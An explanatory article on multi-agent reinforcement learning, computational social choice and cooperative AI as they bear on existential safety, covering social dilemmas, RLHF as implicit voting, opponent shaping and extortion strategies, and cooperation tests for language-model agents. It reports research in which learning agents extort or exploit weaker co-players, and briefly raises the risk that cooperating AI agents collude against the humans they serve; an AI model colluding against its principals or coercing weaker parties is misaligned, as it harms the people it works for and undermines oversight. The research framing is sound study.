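# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and computational social choice as routes to cooperative AI, and their relevance to existential safety

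## What are multi-agent reinforcement learning, computational social choice and existential safety?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several AI agents by reward while they interact, so each agent is part of the others' environment. Computational social choice (CSC) is the study of algorithms and formal rules for making group decisions from individual preferences. Both have roots older than modern AI. Researchers still study a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century, and the mathematical games behind MARL date from 1953. Some researchers now argue that the two fields could help AI systems cooperate with one another and serve whole groups of people. They connect this to existential safety, which means preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction.

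### One learner, then several

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward instead of by worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. An agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, observes its environment and picks an action according to its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and over many games its policy shifts towards moves that tend to lead to wins.

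Researchers usually model several agents learning at once as a partially observed stochastic game. The game has a set of states, each of which fully describes the situation at one moment. Every agent has its own possible actions, observations and reward function. At each step, all the agents act simultaneously, each using only what it has seen so far. Their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward and its own observation of the new state. This observation may be incomplete, as in poker, where players do not see each other's hands.

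The other learners make this much harder than learning alone. What follows from agent *i*'s action depends on what its co-players do at the same moment, so the probabilities that *i* faces are an average over their possible actions, weighted by their policies:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, all actions) × (probability that the co-players' policies give to their actions in s)

Here T is the true rule by which the world moves from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all the actions the co-players might take. Even if T stays fixed, Tᵢ will drift because the co-players keep changing their policies. The simplest response is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment and runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Murphy notes that this may never converge, even with two agents and two actions each.

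*Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) gives the standard division of games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function, as a team of warehouse robots might. In a two-player zero-sum game, the rewards are exact opposites, as in chess. A general-sum game has no such restriction, and most general-sum games involve mixed motives, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal, but each wants a better price.

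Mixed motives matter most for the questions that follow. Agents have no reason to cheat when their rewards are identical and nothing to cooperate about when their rewards are opposed, so trust, deception and broken promises become issues when their interests partly overlap. AI systems working for different people or companies will usually be in this position. Machine learning research, however, has leaned more towards pure conflict than economics has. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) used keywords to sort the multi-agent papers that various fields cite, and found that games of pure conflict took roughly 10–15% of such citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, against 2% in economics. One likely reason is that two-player zero-sum games are easy to analyse, since their solutions come with worst-case guarantees and a standard optimisation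 method computes them efficiently. Such games are also rare. If two players have two actions each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always creates some, if only because two of the players can join forces against the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known mixed-motive game, players A and B each choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

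| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would still be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, because both players' payoffs would rise from 1 to 2. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Overfishing and many arms races have this structure.

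Agents that learn independently both end up defecting, and better optimisation only gets them to this bad outcome faster. Each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own expected reward, which always moves it towards defection, because defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the co-player does.

Pareto improvement is a weak standard, and this will matter when the agents have to bargain. Any move from the outcome (3, 0) to another cell makes A worse off, so (3, 0) passes the Pareto test just as (2, 2) does. Preferring the even split requires another criterion. Murphy lists two, the sum of the payoffs (4 against 3) and their product (4 against 0).

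Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the co-player's last move. Against it, a player who always cooperates gets 2 per round, while one who always defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Always cooperating gives the higher expected total if each round has a better than even chance of being followed by another. If both players know which round is the last, this reason to cooperate can disappear, because defection is best in the last round, hence in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

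### From many preferences to one decision

Social choice theory, by contrast, takes the preferences of many individuals as given and studies the rules that could turn them into one decision. Formally, a voting rule is a function that takes a ranking from each voter and returns a winner or a collective ranking. The choice of function can matter as much as the votes. Suppose nine people rank three options: four rank them A, B, C; three rank them C, B, A; and two rank them B, C, A. If the option with the most first places wins, A wins with four. But five of the nine prefer B to A, and six prefer B to C, so B would beat either option in a head-to-head vote.

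The "computational" part concerns what it takes to carry out such a rule. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) describes the field as using algorithms to model and implement group decisions from information about individuals and their behaviour. Critch includes mechanism design, which means writing rules under which self-interested participants still produce a good result. Carrying out a rule also raises practical questions that are easy to miss in an election with three candidates, such as how much each person must reveal, whether anyone can compute the winner in reasonable time, and what to do when there are too many options to list.

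That last problem is acute for language models, because the "options" are all the responses a model could give. Developers commonly shape those responses by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second model learns to score responses so that the gaps between scores predict the annotators' choices. Under the usual formula, the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean 50%, and a gap of one point means about 73%.
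3. **Optimise the policy.** The language model's policy is its rule for choosing responses. Reinforcement learning shifts it towards responses with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this step. Without the penalty, training tends to overfit to the reward model, which is only an approximation of what people like.

If the annotators share one standard and only make occasional mistakes, the second step is a statistical problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators really disagree, this step becomes a way of deciding between their preferences. Suppose 60% of people want a blunt answer to some medical question and 40% want a gentle one. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score, which settles the dispute for everyone. Under idealised conditions, the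 scores rank responses as the Borda rule would, by how often people prefer each one to the others. A developer who runs RLHF is therefore holding a sort of election, usually without deliberately choosing the voting rule. The annotators are also a small sample of the people the model will serve, and they see only a small fraction of its possible responses.

### Alignment and existential safety

Critch distinguishes AI alignment from AI existential safety, which many writers treat as nearly the same. AI alignment means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a particular person or institution wants (a well-meaning system may try and fail). He sets aside the broader sense in which some people use the word, to mean making AI serve human values in general. AI existential safety means preventing AI from posing risks to humanity whose moral significance is comparable to or greater than that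 of extinction. Because existential safety depends on the state of the whole world, and not only on how each system relates to whoever directs it, a world full of aligned systems might still be unsafe if their owners are in conflict.

To keep such cases apart, he sorts research by the number of humans and the number of AI systems involved, with the humans first. An institution can count as one human if it is united enough to act like one.

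| Humans | AI systems | What falls there |
|---|---|---|
| None | One | Keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those in training |
| None | Several | MARL |
| One | One | Learning what a user prefers; most alignment research |
| One | Several | One person directing a team of agents |
| Several | One | CSC |
| Several | Several | Holding people and companies accountable for what their AI systems do |

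Each field appears under the simplest arrangement it applies to. MARL is in a row with no humans because researchers can study the learning agents without mentioning humans, though in practice somebody owns the agents.

The rows with at least one human come from Critch and Krueger (2020), whose survey *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* covers 29 research directions. They argue that the one-human, one-system case will not last. Once somebody can direct a powerful AI system effectively, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will want to build their own. They leave open whether society needs technical preparation for the resulting world of many stakeholders and systems. As a hopeful precedent, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered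 that CFCs damage the ozone layer. As a troubling one, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing parties' use of trading algorithms. They recommend working on the problem before anyone knows which precedent applies.

### Cooperative AI

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a research programme called cooperative AI, which aims to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a human and the machine that works for that human, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between parties whose interests all count. The programme takes those interests as given and organises the work around four capabilities, which the researchers illustrate with small games.

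*Understanding* comes first because agents can miss a good outcome through ignorance alone. Suppose two researchers are each choosing a topic. One cares which topic it is, and the other only wants to work together. If the second does not know the first's preference, they may choose different topics, which leaves both worse off.

*Communication* helps when there are several equilibria and the agents have to choose the same one. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts hare always gets 0, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. Saying "stag" is enough to coordinate them, since a hunter who expects to be believed does best by hunting the stag. Communication helps less when interests conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, so a driver who hears "I'm going straight" may pretend not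 to have heard.

*Commitment* can work where talk fails. If one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it no longer gains by defecting.

*Institutions* include conventions, norms, formal rules and anything else that structures behaviour from outside the individual agent. They can change the game itself. For example, a fine of 2 for defecting would cut the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1 and make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did. Dafoe and colleagues report a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing such changes is the harder and more important part of the subject.

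None of these capabilities is inherently benign. In the game of chicken, the driver who locks the wheel first avoids a crash and also gets the larger payoff, 1.5 against 0.5 in the version Dafoe and colleagues use. To the other driver, that looks a lot like coercion.

Researchers disagree about how much this kind of work lowers the risk of catastrophe. Critch rated CSC 7 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety and MARL only 2, while others expect more from aligning each AI system with the people who direct it. Researchers also disagree about whether the work raises or lowers the risk, since agents that cooperate well might avoid destructive conflicts or might collude against the humans they are supposed to serve.

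## Can AI agents learn to cooperate when each pursues its own reward?

AI agents can learn to cooperate in small experimental games even when each learns only from its own reward, but ordinary learning algorithms usually lead to mutual defection. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the agents' rewards and by having each agent account for how its co-player learns. The second approach has produced more surprising results, because cooperation tends to result from the agents' attempts to exploit each other.

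### Why separate learners defect

Suppose the co-player in the prisoner's dilemma above cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then pays 2q on average, and defecting pays 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. An agent that cooperates with probability p can therefore expect

p × 2q + (1 − p) × (2q + 1) = 2q + 1 − p.

A learning algorithm moves p in whichever direction raises this total. The total falls by one point for each unit of p, whatever q is, so the algorithm lowers p until the agent always defects. Lowering p by 0.1 raises the agent's reward by 0.1 and lowers the co-player's by 0.2, but the agent's reward doesn't include the co-player's loss.

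Repeating the game helps only if the co-player already reciprocates. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability a after the agent has cooperated, and with probability b after the agent has defected. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 point this round but gains an expected 2γ(a − b) from the next, where γ is the weight it gives to next round's reward relative to this round's. Cooperating therefore raises the agent's total reward only if a − b is greater than 1/(2γ). Tit-for-tat, for which a − b = 1, meets this condition whenever γ is above one half, but agents that start with random policies usually don't. With γ at 0.96, the threshold is 0.52, and if a and b are picked at random between 0 and 1, a exceeds b by that much only about 11% of the time. Most pairs therefore face pressure to defect before either agent has learned to reciprocate.

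Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested this with agents whose policies consisted of five probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. They call an agent a naive learner if it treats its co-player's policy as fixed. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of 1.02 points per round, almost exactly what mutual defection pays. (Their payoffs are those in the previous section's table minus 3. This section converts all results for games that differ only by such a constant.)

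This tendency is strong but has exceptions. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of agents that play repeated games in pairs and learn by following the gradient of their own reward. Differences in learning speed can determine whether the population ends in unconditional defection or in stable, nearly optimal cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate because they value the future enough. This fits the threshold above, since a higher γ reduces the reciprocity needed.

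Separate learners also face the moving target described in the previous section, and matching pennies shows this without any social dilemma. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play each side half the time. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners never settled on it, even with exact gradients. They moved towards predictable strategies that the other player could exploit, and training became unstable.

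A developer who trains all the agents together can avoid much of this by sharing information among them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is usually too expensive, and is impossible if different developers must build the agents separately. Even when learning converges, it may converge to a bad outcome. The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many Nash equilibria, including permanent mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat.

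### When cooperation takes more than one move

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. Sharing a fishery or keeping a river clean takes many moves, and an agent has to learn how to do it as well as whether to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, proposed a way to carry the idea of a social dilemma over to such games. First, label some policies as cooperative and others as defecting, for example by how aggressive they are. Then play them against one another and record the long-run payoffs:

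- R, for each agent when both cooperate
- P, for each agent when both defect
- T, for an agent that defects against a cooperator
- S, for an agent that cooperates with a defector

The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds (both do in the prisoner's dilemma). Leibo and colleagues call T > R "greed", because exploiting a cooperator earns more reward than cooperating with it, and P > S "fear", because defecting protects against exploitation.

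"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" tested independent learners in two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each can fire a beam at the other. Two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns no points, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself. Agents trained for 40 million steps fired often when apples were scarce or when a removed rival stayed away for long, and less when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both get a reward if they are close together when one of them catches it. Raising the reward for joint captures, or widening the area that counts as close, made the wolves hunt together more.

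When Leibo and colleagues summarised each game in a table of four payoffs, both came out as prisoner's dilemmas. Yet the same changes could encourage cooperation in Gathering and discourage it in Wolfpack. Since two situations with the same payoff table can respond in opposite ways to the same change, there is reason for caution about most of the results below, which come from the simple repeated game.

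### Changing the rewards

If an agent's reward ignores the harm it does, one remedy is to change the reward to account for that harm. Inequity aversion does this by subtracting a penalty whenever two agents' rewards are unequal. The penalty can apply to the agent with the higher reward, which resembles guilt, or to the one with the lower reward, which resembles envy.

Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma lose half a point for each point by which they are ahead. A lone defector is 3 points ahead, so its payoff drops from 3 to 1.5. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating still gives an expected payoff of 2q, but defecting now gives 1.5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 0.5q. Cooperating is better once q exceeds two thirds. The guilt-like penalty therefore makes cooperation stable among agents that already cooperate often, but an agent surrounded by defectors still does better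 by defecting.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) reports a similar pattern in more complicated games. The guilt-like penalty worked only if enough agents in the group had it. In a game where somebody had to clear waste, groups of five agents with this penalty learned to cooperate, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. The envy-like penalty could produce cooperation even if only a few agents had it, because those agents punished defectors. Delaying the guilt-like penalty removed its benefit, which suggests that it works partly by linking an action to harm that would otherwise show up only much later.

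Altering rewards works only if somebody controls all the agents or can persuade everyone who does. If a company leaves the penalty out of its own agent, that agent earns 3 points instead of 2 whenever it defects against a guilt-averse agent that cooperates. The method therefore suits agents with one owner much better than agents from rival firms.

Methods for encouraging cooperation can also be sensitive to the exact reward values. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that inequity aversion failed in a prisoner's dilemma without precise tuning. Another method, in which agents learn to pay each other incentives, worked with the original payoffs but failed when the researchers rescaled them, although the dilemma was the same. In their alternative, an agent announces its latest reward if it is doing at least as well as it expected.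 Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that figure. The announcing agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a defector announces 3 to a neighbour that has been averaging 0, the difference is −3, so the defector's reward drops to 0 and its neighbour's rises to 3. Altmann and colleagues prove that this favours mutual cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, and that shifting or rescaling the payoffs makes no difference. The protocol still depends on every agent taking part honestly, because a defector that announced 0 would keep its 3 points.

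### Shaping what the co-player learns

An agent that uses opponent shaping accounts for how its own behaviour changes what its co-player learns. The method leaves the rewards unchanged. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with the Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) algorithm.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, meaning the numbers that learning adjusts, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase

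V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the next learning step agent 2 will take if it is a naive learner, and η is the step size. The step depends on θ₁, because what agent 2 gains by changing its policy depends on how agent 1 plays. Agent 1 can therefore choose its policy partly to influence agent 2's learning.

For small steps, LOLA amounts to the naive update plus one extra term. This term multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that change. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this influence is zero because agent 2 gains one point by defecting whatever agent 1 does, so LOLA makes no difference. In the repeated game, agent 2's gain from cooperating is 2γ(a − b) − 1, where a and b now describe agent 1's responses. Agent 1 can increase that gain by cooperating more often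 after agent 2 cooperates and less often after agent 2 defects. The extra term therefore pushes agent 1 towards tit-for-tat.

The experiments roughly bore this out. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 points per round, close to the 2 for full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat with 81% probability, compared with 21% for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, as reinforcement learning normally requires, LOLA's figures fell to 1.83 points and 66%. Foerster and colleagues also paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner. The table gives agent 1's average payoff per round first.

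| | Agent 2 is naive | Agent 2 uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is naive** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **Agent 1 uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

A self-interested developer who had to pick one of these two algorithms would do better with LOLA whatever the other developer picked. At least in this test, the developer would also have no reason to switch to a more elaborate version that anticipated a LOLA co-player, since it received less reward against LOLA than plain LOLA did.

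The method also worked in a game that takes many moves, though less well. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

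To get these results, a LOLA agent needed access to its co-player's parameters, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. When the agents in the Coin Game instead inferred each other's policies from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins dropped to about 60%. A LOLA agent must also make an assumption about how its co-player learns. When two LOLA agents meet, both assume wrongly that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. LOLA can even move agents away from a stable outcome where ordinary learning would have stayed. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent with each other. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with an algorithm that has strong convergence guarantees.

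Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, drops the explicit model of the co-player (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). It treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a longer game. Each move in that game is a choice of policy for an entire episode, after which the co-player updates, and the shaping agent tries to maximise its reward over many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then discover by trial and error which behaviour leads the co-player to learn something useful to the shaper. This works most simply when only one agent shapes and the others are naive, which leaves open why two shapers would cooperate.

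### Extortion, and how it can turn into cooperation

The answer that Meulemans and colleagues found involves extortion. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortionate strategy makes it worthwhile for the co-player to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains. Suppose agent 1 cooperates 80% of the time after its co-player has cooperated, and never after it has defected. The long-run payoffs per round depend on what the co-player does:

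| Co-player's behaviour | Agent 1 | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Always cooperates | 2.2 | 1.6 |

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains William Press and Freeman Dyson's discovery that a strategy that depends only on the previous round can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs. Here, agent 1's gain over the 1 point for mutual defection is twice the co-player's. The co-player does best by always cooperating, even though agent 1 defects in a fifth of the rounds, so a co-player that simply learns to increase its own reward will learn to give in.

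Two agents that both play this strategy do badly. Each occasional defection sets off another, until both defect permanently and get 1 point each. This is consistent with *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, which reports that extortionate strategies do not last in evolving populations. But if both agents are still learning, each also gives the other a reason to cooperate. Here a − b is 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.52, so either agent can raise its own reward by cooperating more.

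Meulemans and colleagues showed this sequence in training. They had "learning-aware" agents, which can observe how a co-player changes over many episodes, play against naive learners. The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive ones, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortionate agents then trained against each other, both began to cooperate. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting, because no agent was visibly learning from episode to episode, so they never discovered in training that reciprocating could change a co-player's behaviour.

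This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent in effect simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's current policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player, which is also trying to extort, and the two agents end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues found that with many steps of look-ahead, the resemblance disappeared, and both agents kept trying to extort each other and earned little.

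Their own algorithm does not need the co-player's parameters, and it produced cooperation in cases where M-FOS failed. When they used M-FOS to train networks with long memories, the whole group fell into defection. They attributed this to M-FOS giving too much weight to rewards in the current episode and too little to the later episodes in which shaping pays off. In a two-player game about cleaning a river so that apples can grow, agents trained with the new algorithm shared the cleaning more fairly with each other than agents trained with earlier methods did. They also got naive co-players to do more than their share of the cleaning, but these exploited co-players still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods.

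### Cooperation without special machinery

Meulemans and colleagues still had to divide agents into fast, naive learners and slow, learning-aware ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a way for each agent to be both. A network with memory can adapt to what has happened so far in a game without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the parameters much more slowly, over many games.

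Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of co-player it faced and had to infer this from the moves. Weis and colleagues tried two training algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that treats co-players as part of the environment. The other, which they designed, trains a network to predict how a game will continue and then favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, both algorithms led the learning agents to cooperate with each other.

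Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered. When they took away the fixed strategies, so that agents met only other learners, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when they kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start who its co-player was. An agent with that information can store a separate response for each kind of co-player, so it doesn't need to adapt during the game, and its co-player then has no adaptation to shape.

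They also built up the proposed explanation one stage at a time:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise a new strategy within a game and to switch to the best reply.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit its adaptability, pushing it into cooperation on unequal terms.
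3. **Cooperation.** They trained two of the extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and the parameter updates then reinforced the change from game to game.

In the mixed training, all of this happened together. Partway through training, agents tried to extort each other early in a game, then cooperated more later in the same game.

The experiment removes much of what made earlier opponent shaping unrealistic. The agents do not see each other's parameters, make no assumption about how their co-players learn, and use a standard training algorithm. Large language models also learn in context and train on very varied behaviour, so Weis and colleagues suggest that cooperation might arise in them in a similar way. The experiment was much simpler than that setting, with small networks that had a memory of 128 numbers and played one game with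 two players and two moves. The game also had a known end, after 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues argue that this is long enough to stand in for an endless game with networks this small, but a more capable agent might learn to defect in the last round and then, by the reasoning in the previous section, in earlier ones.

The last stage was also less reliable with the standard algorithm. Pairs of extortionate A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. This did not happen in the full mixed training, so the fixed strategies may help keep cooperation stable as well as start it.

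A more basic concern is that agents learn to cooperate with co-players that can push back, but nothing in this process makes them treat others well in general. During this training, they defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate, and the second stage shows how they treat a co-player that adapts but cannot change its long-run policy. Cooperation between two such agents is therefore weak evidence about how either would treat a less capable partner.

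### Two methods from autumn 2026

A November 2026 method shows the same difference between playing equals and playing easier targets. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a second layer of learning to discover the learning algorithm. After each match, a separate network takes the agent's own experience and payoffs as input and outputs a change to the agent's policy. After training, it needs no access to the co-player's parameters, policy or rewards. The learned algorithm can also be used in some other simple games without retraining.

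Two copies of this agent, starting from random policies, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and almost always by the end. Against a naive learner, the agent ended up cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. To test whether shaping explained the naive learner's cooperation, Lee and colleagues froze the agent's policy after the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how the agent kept changing its play.

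The training setup encouraged copies to cooperate. When copies met during training, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of the two agents' rewards, which removed the conflict of interest between them. The method also failed to learn any shaping in the Coin Game, where it behaved much like an ordinary learner.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more direct approach, an agent that gets a naive co-player to cooperate on equal terms. The agent sees only its own rewards, so it estimates how an action affects its co-player by predicting the co-player's response and then calculating what the outcome would be worth to itself if their roles were reversed. It learns a cooperative policy that adds this value to its own and a hostile policy that subtracts it. It starts with the cooperative policy, switches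 to the hostile one for a fixed period if the co-player's actions have harmed it too much, and then goes back to cooperating.

Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent against an agent using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Two PPO agents defected and got 2 points between them. A PPO agent paired with the switching agent learned to cooperate, and together they got 5.99 out of a possible 6, so both cooperated almost all the time. The threat of retaliation was essential. When the cooperative policy was used alone, the PPO agent exploited it, getting 3.7 points to its partner's 0.7.

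The designers built in this reciprocity rather than having it emerge from self-interest, so the result is better evidence of how to build a cooperative agent than of whether selfish ones will become cooperative. Switching helped less in the river-cleaning game, where the main difficulty was dividing up the work. There, a purely cooperative agent paired with a PPO agent earned an average of 18 points between them, compared with 16 with switching and 14 for two PPO agents, though results varied a lot between runs. Morri and colleagues limited the method to two players because an agent then knows who defected and whom its retaliation will hit. In a larger group that shares one river, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a free-rider also punishes everyone who kept cleaning.

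## Do language-model agents cooperate with agents they have not met?

Language-model agents can cooperate with strangers, but whether they do depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the partner. The strongest models of late 2026 can write game-playing programs that work well with unfamiliar programs, as long as all players share the same reward. When interests conflict, some models cooperate most of the time and others almost never do. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make models greedier in these games.

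### Why success with training partners proves little

Agents that train together can pick up habits that work only among themselves. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together for a shared score. In one kitchen, reinforcement-learning agents trained with copies of themselves averaged 172 points with those copies, but only 36 with agents from separate runs of the same training. In another kitchen, the average fell from 145 to −81. Neither player gains from these failures, which happen because each pair has settled on its own arbitrary conventions. For example, one pair might learn that the player on the left always fetches the ingredients, and another pair the opposite.

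Melting Pot, a set of test games for MARL, made playing with strangers part of the standard test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) divides each test into a "substrate" (the map, objects and physical rules) and a "background population" of other agents. The agents under test may practise in the substrate, but they meet the background population only during the test, when they can no longer learn. Most games have around eight players, and some have as many as sixteen. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) says the test usually mixes these strangers with familiar agents. Because the map and rules stay the same, a lower score than in training suggests that the agents have trouble playing with strangers.

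### The Concordia contest

A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference applied this design to language models. Twenty-five teams submitted agents to play in five kinds of text-based story (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). In the stories, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The teams could practise on public versions, but the final test used new variations and unfamiliar co-players.

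The organisers tested each agent in two modes. In "visitor" mode, strangers were the majority, so the agent had to recognise their way of cooperating and fit in. In "resident" mode, copies of the agent were the majority, which tested whether cooperation survived strangers who might not cooperate. All teams used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the code around it.

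The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest score a scenario allowed) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require. Agents scored roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring them to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

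The average is weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 was small even for 2024 and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to those. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a worker who stays at work during a strike may be free-riding, or may have wanted a strike and failed to persuade anyone.

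### Being able to cooperate

An agent may fail to cooperate because it lacks either the ability or the disposition. It has the ability if it can find and carry out a plan that benefits everyone, and the disposition if it chooses such a plan even when it could gain by defecting. Games with a shared reward test only ability, because nobody can gain by defecting. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma tests almost nothing but disposition, because cooperating only requires picking an option.

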